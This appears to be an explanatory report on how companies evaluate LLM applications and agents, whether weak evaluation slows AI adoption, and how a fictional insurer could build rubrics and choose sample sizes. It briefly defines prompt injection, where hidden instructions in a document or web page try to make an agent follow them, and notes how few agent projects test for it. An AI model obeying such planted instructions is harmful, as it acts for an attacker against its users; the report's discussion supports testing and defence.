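Twelve of the 19 practitioners began with what they called "vibe checks", trying the product to see whether the output felt right. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that this is a necessary adaptation to language models and deserves support. Besides the poor fit of public benchmarks, they point out that people can legitimately disagree about what a good answer is and that familiar scores often don't match users' experience. New evaluation tools also take time to learn, and a small team may not benefit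 enough to justify it. A person reading the output may notice a problem that no existing metric measures.

User tests support this. In one, the developers of a voice product for cars saw the model do something only roughly related to the request and considered it a bug. But the user was delighted and said the model had done what they wanted. An automated test written by the developers would have recorded a failure.

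The opposing view is that informal inspection is a stage teams should move past. Van der Maden and colleagues attribute this view to an earlier study by Zhou and colleagues, which described people evaluating computer-written text as in an "in-between phase" of using whatever metrics they could find. Nahar and colleagues similarly treat manual checking as slow and open to inconsistency, and describe teams trying to automate what they can. Many of van der Maden and colleagues' participants would agree. They called their methods unscientific, and most of the 11 who were trying to turn their checks into a reusable system hadn't got as far as they wanted.

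The two sides are partly talking about different uses of inspection. Inspection is a good way to discover what to test. One participant, who works on tools for law enforcement, first tries prompts by hand to learn what to look for. He then generates many more responses with different models and settings, and puts them in a spreadsheet for users to rate. A designer of a creative writing assistant scored each response out of ten in a similar spreadsheet, but her scores still depended on whether a character sounded right to her.

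Inspection is much weaker as the sole basis for a release. If 10% of the insurer's letters are wrong and a manager reads 20 of them, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At an error rate of 5%, it is about 36%. So even a manager who recognises every error could easily see none when the error rate is high enough to make review worthwhile. To decide on a release, the insurer needs a larger sample and a written definition of an error, even if the people who write the definition begin with a vague sense that some letters are bad.

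Automated evaluation has its own problems. Some Microsoft employees called their model judges "flaky" because the judges gave different verdicts on similar responses. Nahar and colleagues also found teams using a model judge for tasks that a simple program would have done better, such as checking whether generated code follows the rules of its programming language. In their survey, 65.6% of respondents reported that they had to repeat unreliable model-based evaluations to find out whether a failure was real.

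### Tests of the code around the model

An agent also contains a lot of ordinary software, called the harness, which passes instructions to the model, interprets the reply and calls the tools the model selects. Developers can test much of the harness without a real model. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes how to replace the model with a mock, a stand-in that immediately returns a reply the tester has chosen. The insurer could have a mock return a letter with no amount in it and check that the harness rejects the letter. Such a test gives the same result every time, but it can't show how often the real model leaves out the amount.

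Open-source projects give an idea of how common these tests are, because anyone can read their code. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 agent projects. They found conventional software tests in 87.3% of them, but only 49.7% had anything like an evaluation of the agent's behaviour, such as a benchmark or a red-team scenario. Only eight (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection and similar attacks. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document or web page in the hope that the agent will follow them.

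*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same imbalance in 39 frameworks and 439 applications. Developers mostly tested the predictable parts and largely neglected prompts and the model's behaviour. Both studies cover only what developers publish, so a company that keeps its test set private because it contains customer data would appear to have none. Having a test also doesn't mean that the test is any good.

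*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how thoroughly ten widely used open-source agents were tested. It focused on code that depends on the model's output, such as code that reads an amount from a reply and decides what to do next. On average, the tests ran only 44% of the lines in this code, but few agents were close to that average, and the figure ranged from 5% to 93%.

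A test can run a line of code without detecting a fault in it. Xiong and colleagues therefore used mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program and counts how many cause a test to fail. The tests caught 33.6% of the planted faults. Even excellent tests might not reach 100%, because some planted faults may not change what a program does, but tests that miss two thirds of them could also miss many real mistakes.

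These agents seem to have thin tests throughout. On average, tests ran 49% of the lines in each whole project and 44% of those in model-dependent code, the code that handles model output. They ran 37% of branches, the alternative paths a program can take at a decision, across the whole project and 41% in model-dependent code. These averages don't clearly support the study's portrayal of model-dependent code as especially neglected.

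Better tests of this code find real faults. Xiong and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to write tests for harnesses, and it found 122 bugs in the agents they studied. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 when the paper appeared. On a separate set of 250 past bugs in the agents, the tool's tests detected 43, compared with 2 for the best existing test generator.

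## Is weak evaluation what holds adoption back?

Many companies test their AI applications poorly. It doesn't follow that they would use AI more if they tested better, although some prominent people in the industry believe they would.

Andrew Ng made a cautious version of the claim in *We Need Better Evals for LLM Applications*, where he called evaluation a barrier to faster progress in generative AI. He was writing about developers. If a team has agents that research and write articles but can't measure whether adding a fact-checking agent improves the result, it doesn't know whether to keep that agent. That slows product improvement, which affects adoption only indirectly. Ng also worried about the price of testing, though in his example a team that tries 20 ideas in a day on 1,000 test inputs spends only $200. His company DeepLearning.AI sells courses to developers, so he has some commercial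 interest in what they think they need to learn.

Ali Ghodsi, the head of the data software company Databricks, went further in June 2025. According to INFORMS's *The Evaluation Crisis* (2025), he told CNBC that evaluation was a bottleneck to AI adoption that executives don't discuss enough. Companies want an agent to do a specific job, he said, "but how do we know how it's doing?" This account is second-hand, and its author works for Runloop, which sells benchmarking for coding agents. Databricks had a commercial interest too. According to AIM Research's *It's Actually Really Hard To Succeed With Data And AI*, the company used its conference that month to launch Agent Bricks, which automates building and evaluating agents. Databricks' promotional page *Measure AI Quality* makes the strongest version of the claim, that the bottleneck to adoption is measurement, not "raw intelligence".

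Ghodsi has also named other obstacles. In his keynote at the same conference, he called complexity, high costs and dependence on one supplier's technology the "biggest problem", according to SiliconANGLE's *Building for a new era* (2025). Lichtenberg's *CEO of a $134 billion software giant blasts companies* (2025) reported that by December he saw security and data governance (control over who may use which data) as the main bottlenecks. In June 2026, he told Bloomberg that agents lack context, meaning knowledge of a company's documents and processes, and that security approvals were the main limit on deployment (*Context Needed to Reach AGI, Says Databricks CEO*, 2026). The interview also covered a new Databricks product that supplies context. He may have been right each time, since large companies have all these problems. But his remarks are poor evidence about which problem matters most,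 because his company sells remedies for most of them.

### What would make it the bottleneck

Here, a bottleneck is the constraint whose removal would raise adoption most. Counting complaints about each constraint doesn't identify it. Suppose 100 insurers want an AI assistant to draft their claim letters and none has one. Some lack skilled staff, some are unsure what the law allows, and some can't tell whether the drafts are good enough.

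| What stands in the way | Number of insurers |
|---|---|
| Skills and legal doubts | 45 |
| Skills only | 10 |
| Skills and evaluation | 5 |
| Legal doubts only | 5 |
| Evaluation only | 20 |
| Something else | 15 |

In a survey, 60 of these insurers would mention skills, 50 the law and only 25 evaluation. But many have more than one problem, so fixing skills alone would let only 10 go ahead. Fixing the law alone would let 5 go ahead, and fixing evaluation alone would let 20, so evaluation is the bottleneck even though it would come last in the survey. Fixing both skills and the law would let 60 go ahead. To find the bottleneck, you need to know which problems occur together, and surveys of barriers rarely include that information.

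Weak evaluation could be a minor obstacle to adoption if that means using AI at all, but a major one if it means letting AI's output take effect without a person checking it. The insurer with the claims assistant could start using it now if handlers checked every draft. A reliable test would help the insurer decide whether to stop checking, which saves time only if fewer than about 4.6% of the drafts are wrong.

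### Whether companies use AI at all

In the survey period that ended on 3 May 2026, 19.8% of US businesses used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. In finance and insurance the figure was 33.9%. Such estimates depend heavily on the survey's question and sample. The Federal Reserve (2026) cites a comparison of 16 US surveys whose estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 ranged from about 5% to 40%.

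In its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), the U.S. Census Bureau also asks businesses that don't plan to use AI in the next six months why they don't. The form lists ten reasons, none of them about checking output, and has a space for others. The closest are that AI "is not a mature enough technology yet" and that previous or current use "did not meet expectations". A company could choose either because the output was bad, even if it had no trouble recognizing that.

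Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* gives one state's answers from a round of the survey that ran from November 2025 to February 2026. About 63% of the businesses with no plans to use AI said it didn't apply to them. Roughly 22% cited a lack of knowledge about AI, and about as many cited privacy or security concerns, while only 7% cited cost and 6% a lack of skilled workers. The national answers may differ somewhat, but NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that the share of businesses that didn't plan to use AI was nearly the same in the state (56.4%) as nationally (56.2%).

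In the Bureau's first survey of this kind, in the winter of 2023–24, 80.9% of businesses nationally that didn't expect to use AI said it was inapplicable to them. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024) suggest barber shops, nail salons and dry cleaners as examples in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*. Better evaluation wouldn't help a business that has no use for AI. But Bonney and colleagues also warn that some businesses may have chosen this answer because they didn't know what AI could do. These percentages also count every business equally, regardless of size. In the winter of 2025–26, 18% of US firms used AI, but those firms had 32% of the employees, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). The Census answers therefore describe the typical business better than the typical large insurer.

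Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, gets quite different answers, mainly because it asks companies that considered AI but decided against it. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, reports the 2025 figures. Among these companies, 70.3% cited a lack of relevant expertise, 53.6% unclear legal consequences and 52.7% concerns about data protection. Only 17.8% said AI wasn't useful to them.

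The survey asked for reasons only from firms with at least ten people that had considered using AI but weren't using it. These made up 11.1% of all firms of that size in the industries covered, and 7.8% of all firms cited a lack of expertise. About 20% already used AI. The remaining 69% or so neither used it nor had ever considered it, and Eurostat has no reasons from them. The survey also excludes the financial sector, so it wouldn't cover the fictional insurer.

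Markeviciute's *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* lists eight reasons from the Eurostat data. The four not covered above are cost, incompatibility with existing systems, missing data and ethical concerns. None of these is about checking output either. An insurer with nobody who can build a test might tick "lack of expertise", and one that doesn't know who is liable for a wrong letter might tick legal uncertainty. So some of these answers probably reflect evaluation problems. Nobody can tell how many, because a company that needs someone to install the software would also tick "lack of expertise".

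Many companies choose an answer related to evaluation when a survey offers one. When YouGov asked UK businesses what held them back from fully embracing AI, accuracy or reliability came first at 39%, followed by data privacy and security at 29%, with a lack of skills at only 20%. Quality was also a leading barrier in a survey by LangChain, which sells tools for building and testing agents. Evaluation may have a low profile in the official statistics partly because of the answer choices those surveys offer.

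But "accuracy" is a slightly different complaint from weak evaluation. If 10% of the insurer's letters are wrong, a good test will detect the errors but won't correct them. Ng's argument links the two, since a team that can measure errors should find it easier to reduce them. That takes time, however, and depends on whether the team can fix what it finds.

Weak evaluation probably isn't what stops companies from using AI at all. Most companies without AI either see no use for it or have never considered it, and a company that does see a use can start by having a person check everything. Employees who ask a model to draft an email already work this way. Writing and editing produce the kind of output that is hardest to check automatically, yet *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that they were by far the most common use of generative AI, at 85% of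 the US businesses whose employees used it.

### How much companies let AI do unreviewed

There is better evidence here that weak evaluation holds adoption back. In August 2026, VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed 140 of its readers and panel members about how their organisations test AI agents. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 42% expected to keep human approval of changes to live systems for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July. Another 32% already allowed some low-risk changes based on automated tests alone, and 24% were working towards this.

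In the previous year, 61% of organisations that test before release had at least one AI feature pass its tests and then cause a failure that customers noticed. Thirty percent of respondents expected reliability spending to grow most in human review, and 21% expected it to grow most in automated evaluation. Companies that trusted their tests more would presumably need less review, so these answers fit the claim that weak evaluation limits what companies let AI do.

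These numbers are uncertain, though. The 42% represents about 50 people. Respondents chose to take part, and even with a random sample the true figure could be anywhere from about 33% to 51%. The July and August surveys also had separate groups of respondents. Plumb points out that August's group included more people with the final say on AI purchases, and that support for unreviewed changes fell among those people too, from 88% to 61%. That rules out one difference between the groups as the explanation for the drop. But reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools nearly doubled in the same month, from 31% to 59%, and it is hard to believe that so many large companies adopted a new tool in four weeks. The groups probably differed in other ways too, which may explain some or all of the apparent rise in caution.

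The 61% is less damning than it looks, because it depends on how often a company releases something. Suppose its tests are good enough that a release which passes has only a 5% chance of causing a visible failure. With 20 releases a year, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

So most companies could report a failure even if their tests were right 19 times out of 20. Ordinary software also fails after passing its tests, but the survey has no comparable figure for it.

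Companies may also keep human approval for reasons that better tests wouldn't remove. If the insurer knew that 10% of its letters were wrong, it should still review them. Better evaluation leads to less review only where an application is already good enough and the company doesn't know it. If only 2% of the insurer's letters were wrong, finding that out would let it stop routine checks and save about 470 hours a month. A test might equally show that a company should check more. The claim depends mostly on how many respondents were in each position, which VentureBeat didn't ask.

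### Does coding support the claim?

Software teams have gone further than most in letting agents work by themselves, and compilers and test suites make code unusually easy to check. We would expect this pattern if weak evaluation is holding back adoption in other kinds of work.

Coding is less dominant when measured by how many companies use AI for it. In Census data from the winter of 2025–26, coding was a fairly rare use of generative AI overall, though among businesses using generative AI, 34% in the information sector and 24% in professional and technical services used it for code. Far more businesses used it for writing. So coding stands out for how much companies let AI do between human checks, but it is a poor guide to whether they use AI at all.

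Even there, checking may not be the main cause, because models may just be better at code. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. When the researchers had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. A company might therefore give a coding agent more freedom because its work contains fewer errors, not because the errors are easier to find.

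The two explanations are connected, because developers can train a model by rewarding it for code that passes automatic checks. Easy checking may therefore be one reason models are good at code. But if the benefit came through training, an insurer that bought a better test for its letters would get a more accurate estimate of how often the assistant is wrong, without the same improvement in the model.

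Programmers have other advantages. Their work is already digital, and many of them know how AI tools work. They can also usually undo a bad change by restoring the previous version, while the insurer can't take back a letter it has sent.

Researchers could separate these causes by comparing software teams that use the same agent for similar work but differ in how thorough their test suites are. If teams with thorough tests let the agent make more changes without review, easy checking probably matters in its own right. But those teams may also be better in other ways, which would weaken that conclusion.

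### The case for other obstacles

Much of what an agent needs has to be in place before anyone can test the agent. Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, looked at banks, utilities, manufacturers and retailers, and found that deploying agents often depended on cleaning up data, documenting processes and improving internal software. The football club Tottenham Hotspur spent about two years merging customer records and replacing fragmented systems before it launched an agent for fans. Lorica warns that suppliers or the companies themselves published most of these results, and they rarely dwell on failures in such accounts. Still, it makes sense to do this work first. A test might show that the insurer's assistant often fetches last year's policy, but someone would still have to sort out the archive.

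Sometimes adoption stalls because a company lacks a shared system for running agents. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that 88% of its AI trial projects had never reached widespread use. It responded with a common platform on which its teams develop and operate agents. Such a platform can include evaluation tools, as it does at the taxi company Lyft, but it also includes access controls, monitoring and cost management. It is unclear from the 88% figure which of these the trial projects lacked.

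Security concerns can stop a project before anyone considers quality. Ghodsi told Lichtenberg that many of Databricks' older customers can't do anything because they are "so worried about getting hacked". An agent that reads customers' emails and can open their files gives attackers a new way in, even if it scores highly for writing accurate letters. A security team might approve an agent sooner if tests showed that it resisted attacks, so the problem partly overlaps with evaluation. But limiting which files the agent can open is often more effective, and that work is separate from evaluation.

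A lack of skills is the barrier with the broadest support in surveys. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a study of euro-area firms in which it was the most common barrier among those that didn't use AI or used it only sparingly, so it is relevant to how much companies use AI as well as to whether they start. Concerns about privacy, ethics and compatibility with existing systems came next. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that only a third of businesses planning to use AI felt ready to implement it. As in Eurostat's data, though, "skills" covers everything from writing a prompt to designing a test.

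Legal uncertainty differs from the other obstacles because even a good test can't justify dropping review where the law requires it. If the insurer's lawyers are unsure what the law requires, test results might help persuade them, but a clear statement from the regulator would probably help more.

The most general rival explanation for slow adoption is that companies have to reorganise their work, which is slow whatever the technology. Kapoor and colleagues argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than progress in capabilities will. An MIT Sloan article reports a similar view from the researcher Kristina McElheran, that the biggest barriers may be inertia and the costs of adjustment. The article says the same was true of the internet, word processors and double-entry bookkeeping. This is a strong argument against the claim that weak evaluation holds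 adoption back. A word processor's output is easy to check, because it prints what its user types. If offices were slow to adopt even that, slow adoption of AI may have nothing to do with the difficulty of checking its output.

Even if a test proved that 99.5% of the insurer's letters were right, managers would still need time to decide who is responsible for an unsigned letter, move handlers to other work, set up a way to catch complaints early and persuade the staff who used to check every draft. None of this requires a better test, though people would surely agree to the changes more readily if they had a convincing one.

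Kapoor and colleagues state the thesis about organisational change without measuring it, in an essay announcing a research organisation they are founding to study bottlenecks to AI's effects. One of their examples also shows how hard it is to separate evaluation from organisational change as explanations. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. A trial tests whether a drug works and is safe, so the slow institution is itself an evaluation, although of the drug and not the AI. Two of the three authors had earlier argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that the difficulty of testing and validating AI slows its use in safety-critical fields. In those fields, evaluation may be a large part of the organisational change companies need to make.

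On current evidence, weak evaluation is a plausible bottleneck to using AI output without human review at companies that have already solved their data, security and legal problems. It is a much less plausible bottleneck at companies still struggling with those problems. Nobody has measured how many companies are in each group.

### A study that could settle it

A randomised trial could compare the constraints directly. A cloud supplier or a government programme would recruit companies that each have a working trial version of an AI application and still check all its output or haven't released it. It would then offer three kinds of help:

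- evaluation: experts to build a test set, a grader with known error rates, and monitoring after release
- technical work: connecting data and getting the application through a security review
- law and skills: legal advice and staff training

Each company would have an independent 50% chance of receiving each of the three kinds, so some would get all three and some none. The combinations matter because some companies, like the 45 insurers in the table, need both skills and legal clarity and would gain nothing from either alone.

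After a year, researchers would record whether each application was in use and what share of its output took effect without review. Experts would also need to check a random sample of that output, because otherwise a bad test that gave companies false confidence would look like a success.

If 30% of companies would release their application without a given kind of help and 45% would with it, a trial of about 330 companies, half of them given the help, would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing that help with evaluation did more than help with data or law would take considerably more companies, because the difference between two useful kinds of help is likely to be smaller. The researchers would also have to confirm that the help removed the problem it targeted. If a company still couldn't estimate its application's error rate after help with evaluation, its failure to release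 wouldn't be evidence for or against the claim that weak evaluation holds adoption back.

Some companies might release less because better tests uncovered serious faults. That would be good for their customers, but it would count against the idea that better evaluation raises adoption, at least in the first year.

The Census Bureau and Eurostat could start much more cheaply by adding the answer "we cannot tell whether the output is good enough" to their forms. They could offer it to a random half of respondents and see which other answers that half chose less often. A sharp drop in "lack of expertise" would show that many companies that now blame skills have trouble with evaluation. About 117,000 businesses answered the latest Census supplement, so even a modest change would be visible.

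## How can a company build a test it can rely on?

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught AI evaluation to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, recommend starting with error analysis, in which people read real outputs, note what is wrong and derive the criteria from the faults they find. The insurer would therefore read real letters from its system before listing everything a good one should contain. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, calls it a common mistake to write a rubric, a set of criteria for judging outputs, before looking at any data. The advice comes mostly from consulting and teaching rather than controlled experiments, and the two sell a course on it. But it is unusually detailed, and research on how people grade supports its main point.

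### Reading before writing criteria

The insurer first collects about 100 traces that differ in claim type, size and policy version. An experienced handler reads each letter alongside its claim file and describes any problems in plain words. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, suggest noting only the first failure in a trace, because one mistake often causes others. For example, an assistant that fetches the wrong policy will probably also quote the wrong limit and offer the wrong amount.

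The handler should read at least the first 30 letters without a model's help. Husain and Shankar (2026) warn in *How many examples do I need for an eval?* that a model's suggestions can influence what the handler notices if they come too early. After that, an AI agent can search the remaining letters for similar faults, and the handler accepts or rejects each suggestion. They continue until new letters stop revealing new types of fault. Even then they may have missed some, since a fault that affects 1% of letters has a 37% chance of not appearing among 100.

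Next, the handler groups the notes and counts the notes in each group. Suppose six letters rely on outdated policy wording, four omit the appeal deadline and three give an unclear reason for a refusal. If the prompt never asked for the appeal deadline, the insurer should add that instruction and see if the fault disappears before building a test for it. *AI Evals*, a longer guide by the same pair, recommends building automated checks mainly for faults that persist after such repairs.

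### From faults to criteria

Each remaining group becomes a yes-or-no question. Graders can answer "Does the letter name the clause behind the refusal and the fact that triggered it?" more consistently than "Is the refusal clear?", which leaves too much to their judgment. Husain and Shankar prefer pass-or-fail criteria to five-point scales because graders disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and tend to choose the middle when unsure. Pass-or-fail criteria can still give the partial credit that Anthropic recommends for tasks with several components. If a letter must include five facts, each can have its own check, so a letter that gets four right earns partial credit.

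For criteria about facts, the handler writes a reference answer for each test claim. Anthropic also recommends preparing, for each test case, one complete output that passes every grader, which shows that the case is solvable and the graders work. Preparing this output can expose mistakes in the test. In some tasks, the evaluation group METR instructed agents to reach a certain score, but the grader required a higher one, so models that followed the instructions lost points.

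The cases also need to cover both when each rule applies and when it doesn't. If the insurer tests its signature rule only with letters about a death, an assistant that requires a senior colleague's signature on every letter will pass. The insurer should also include letters that don't need one.

Adding more criteria can make a test worse. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), ten generic checks for agreement with source documents passed only 41% of the answers that people had judged faithful, while a model asked for a single overall verdict passed 81%. An answer had to pass all ten checks, so small rates of false rejection added up. If each check independently passed 91.5% of good answers, all ten would pass only:

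0.915¹⁰ ≈ 41%

Many of these checks required content that the task did not call for. A criterion based on an observed fault is less likely to do that.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence that people should choose the criteria. For an application that writes product descriptions, four checks based on criteria chosen by people caught 73% of the bad outputs, while nine checks from a fully automated system caught 49%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good outputs. For an application that extracted information from medical conversations, both approaches caught 33% of the bad outputs, but the one with human input needed three checks instead of five.

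### Criteria drift

The same study is better known for finding "criteria drift", in which people revise their standards while grading. Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners write checks for an application that picks out well-known names from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading.

Some participants added a criterion when they saw a new type of fault, and others reinterpreted an existing criterion. Two participants initially failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most items in an output be proper nouns. One of the two also failed outputs they didn't consider bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades.

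The participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so their criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because participants were changing their standards in response to the outputs they saw, and new outputs would keep coming. They compare this to courts, which keep refining their standards as new cases arrive.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the question of whether such changes are genuine or whether people are fitting their criteria to the particular outputs they see. If one of the insurer's handlers realises after 30 letters that customers need to know which clause applies, the new criterion improves the test. But if the handler stops failing letters without an appeal deadline because so many lack one, the score rises without the letters getting any better. The insurer could require handlers to justify every change in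 terms of customers, the law or the cost of errors, and then regrade the earlier letters under the new criteria.

Later tools mostly try to make drift visible and easy to handle. Husain describes one in which an AI agent updates the list of faults as a person annotates, and rechecks earlier records for each new pattern. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, which compares records with each other and uses the comparisons to derive scoring criteria and rules. Users can inspect and edit the rules. In one example, a model gave the highest severity score to both a child with no pulse and an injured child who was making eye contact, although clinicians had rated the second child two levels lower. With an ordinary prompt, a clinician can't tell why the model gave both children the same score, but Attune shows the rules it used.

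Attune scored records more accurately than ordinary prompts did on three datasets. Users can also score some records themselves and track how closely its scores match theirs. But they choose those records while adjusting the rules, so a close match doesn't show how well the rules will work on new records.

Letting a model revise a rubric by itself is risky. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, a rubric built from people's grades failed any report that omitted a real risk. A model reviewing the rubric deleted that check as "vague", and the share of unanticipated omissions the rubric caught fell from 100% to between 8% and 25%. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that when rubrics were clarified without human grades, model judges agreed more with each other but no more with people. The insurer should therefore test a rubric change as it would a software change, by running the new rubric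 on a set of letters with agreed verdicts before accepting it.

### When experts disagree

Anthropic's standard for a good test case is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The insurer can check whether its criteria meet this standard by having two handlers grade the same 100 letters without consulting each other. Suppose both pass 91 letters, both fail one, and each fails four that the other passes. They agree on 92% of all the letters, but on only one of the nine that at least one of them failed.

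Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Each handler passes 95% of the letters, so they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them by chance. They actually agree on 92%, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16.

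A study of medical research papers, *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), found a similar contrast. At least two of three experts gave the same answer to 92% of multiple-choice questions, but Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure for any number of graders, was only 0.34. The researchers thought alpha gave too much weight to single differing answers. But agreement between two of three experts is easy to reach, and on a yes-or-no question at least two will always agree.

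Kappa can also be unstable when failures are rare. If the two handlers had agreed on two failures instead of one, and each had still failed five letters in total, kappa would have jumped to 0.37. Kappa is a useful warning sign, but the insurer will learn more by reading the eight disputed letters.

Experts often disagree even when they apply the same written criteria. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, agreement between two experts had a kappa of 0.59. The practitioner's guide *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* reports often seeing values as low as 0.2 to 0.3. When clinicians in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) ranked outputs with rubrics they had written, the median correlation between two clinicians' rankings was about 0.4. Ignoring ties, that means they put roughly 70% of pairs of outputs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

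When handlers disagree, *AI Evals* recommends that they discuss which part of the rubric caused the disagreement, add a rule or an example that settles it, and regrade the affected letters. If they still disagree, a designated expert decides and records the reason. Some disagreements are oversights. According to *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, tired graders can miss as many as half the defects after looking at hundreds of samples, so short grading sessions may help more than a longer rubric. A manager should settle disagreements about company policy, such as how much benefit of the doubt a customer deserves.

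For most small and medium-sized companies, *AI Evals* recommends having one expert set the standard from the start. This is cheaper and avoids long arguments, but it hides disagreement and doesn't show that the expert is right. A second handler could grade 50 of the letters in about four hours, which would reveal any serious differences.

### How many letters are enough?

Once the criteria are stable, the insurer can estimate the assistant's error rate from a random sample of recent claims. It can't use the 100 letters from the error analysis, because it chose them for variety. It also needs an error-rate threshold, which should depend on the consequences of errors. By the earlier calculation, review saves time if more than about 4.6% of drafts are wrong.

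Suppose the handlers find two errors in 100 letters. The estimated error rate is 2%, but the true rate could be well above or below that. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. Here it runs from 0.2% to 7.0%, so the test hasn't shown that the rate is below 4.6%. A larger sample with the same share of errors gives a lower upper limit:

| Letters graded | Errors found | Upper 95% limit | Hours of grading |
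|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 7.0% | 8 |
| 200 | 4 | 5.0% | 17 |
| 300 | 6 | 4.3% | 25 |
| 400 | 8 | 3.9% | 33 |

With eight errors in 400 letters, the insurer can be fairly confident that the error rate is below the threshold, assuming the handlers catch every error. If they miss half, the true rate is probably about 4%, and the upper limit is much higher than the table shows. If a model does the grading, the insurer has to correct for its mistakes too.

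The smallest sample that could show a rate below the threshold is one with no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of finding no errors in n letters would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% for 64 letters gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/64) ≈ 4.57%

So if none of 64 letters is wrong, the insurer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 4.6%. This is a one-sided limit, which allows a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the rate is low enough. The limits in the table come from two-sided intervals and allow only 2.5%. By that standard, the insurer would need 78 letters without an error.

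Even a good assistant will often fail a small test. If 2% of its letters are wrong, it has only a 27% chance of writing 64 letters without an error. With 400 letters, the insurer could accept up to ten errors and still keep the upper limit on the error rate below 4.6%. The same assistant would then pass about 82% of the time.

Most published rules of thumb for sample sizes aren't meant for estimating an error rate. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to an agent often have large effects. Such a set is sensible for checking whether known problems have been fixed, but it can't be used to estimate the error rate, because the tasks were chosen for having failed. Even 50 randomly chosen letters without an error would leave a one-sided 95% upper limit of 5.8% on the error rate.

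It is reasonable for the insurer to insist that the upper limit is below the threshold before it drops review, because the 120 minutes per wrong letter leaves out some of the harm to customers, and the insurer can't recall a letter. If it cared only about its expected working time, it could act on its best estimate, and two errors in 100 would favour dropping review. Grading another 300 letters takes 25 hours, while a wrong decision about review could waste hundreds of hours a month.

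### Related letters and rare disasters

These limits assume that errors in different letters are independent. Suppose the 400 letters come from 80 claims, with five letters each. If the assistant misreads a policy once, it may get several letters about that claim wrong. Statisticians estimate the loss of information with the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of letters per claim and ρ measures how similar the results within a claim are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With m = 5 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so the 400 letters contain about as much information as 182 independent ones. Eight errors would then give an upper limit a little over 5%, above the threshold. The insurer can avoid this by sampling one letter from each claim.

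Random samples are also bad at finding rare, severe errors. Suppose the assistant occasionally includes one customer's medical details in a letter to another, and each case causes 3,000 minutes of work. If ordinary errors affect 2% of letters, checking for them saves an average of 108 × 0.02 = 2.16 minutes per letter. Review takes 5 minutes, so it must save another 2.84 minutes per letter to break even. Catching a severe error saves 2,988 minutes, so review breaks even if about one letter in 1,050 contains one.

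At that rate, a random sample of 400 letters has a 68% chance of containing no severe error. To show that the rate is lower, handlers would have to check about 3,150 letters, which would take more than 260 hours, and find no severe errors.

The insurer should look for these errors where they are likely to occur. *AI Evals* suggests searching for signals that often accompany failures, such as repeated attempts, unusually long traces or a particular sequence of tool calls. Here, handlers could examine claims that involve two customers or people with the same surname. A program could also check every letter for policy numbers that don't belong to the recipient.

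A targeted sample overstates how common a fault is because it comes from the riskiest cases. The insurer can correct for this if it samples randomly within each group and knows the groups' sizes. If it grades 200 payments and 200 refusals, but refusals make up 20% of all letters, the overall error rate is 0.8 times the error rate for payments plus 0.2 times the error rate for refusals.

### Comparing two versions

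Andrew Ng writes in *We Need Better Evals for LLM Applications* that scores from a model judge are sometimes too noisy to show whether a change helped. Running both versions on the same cases can reduce the noise. Suppose the old prompt gets 20 of 400 letters wrong and the new one gets 10 wrong. If each prompt had been tested on a separate sample of letters, two equally good prompts would differ by at least this much about 6% of the time by chance.

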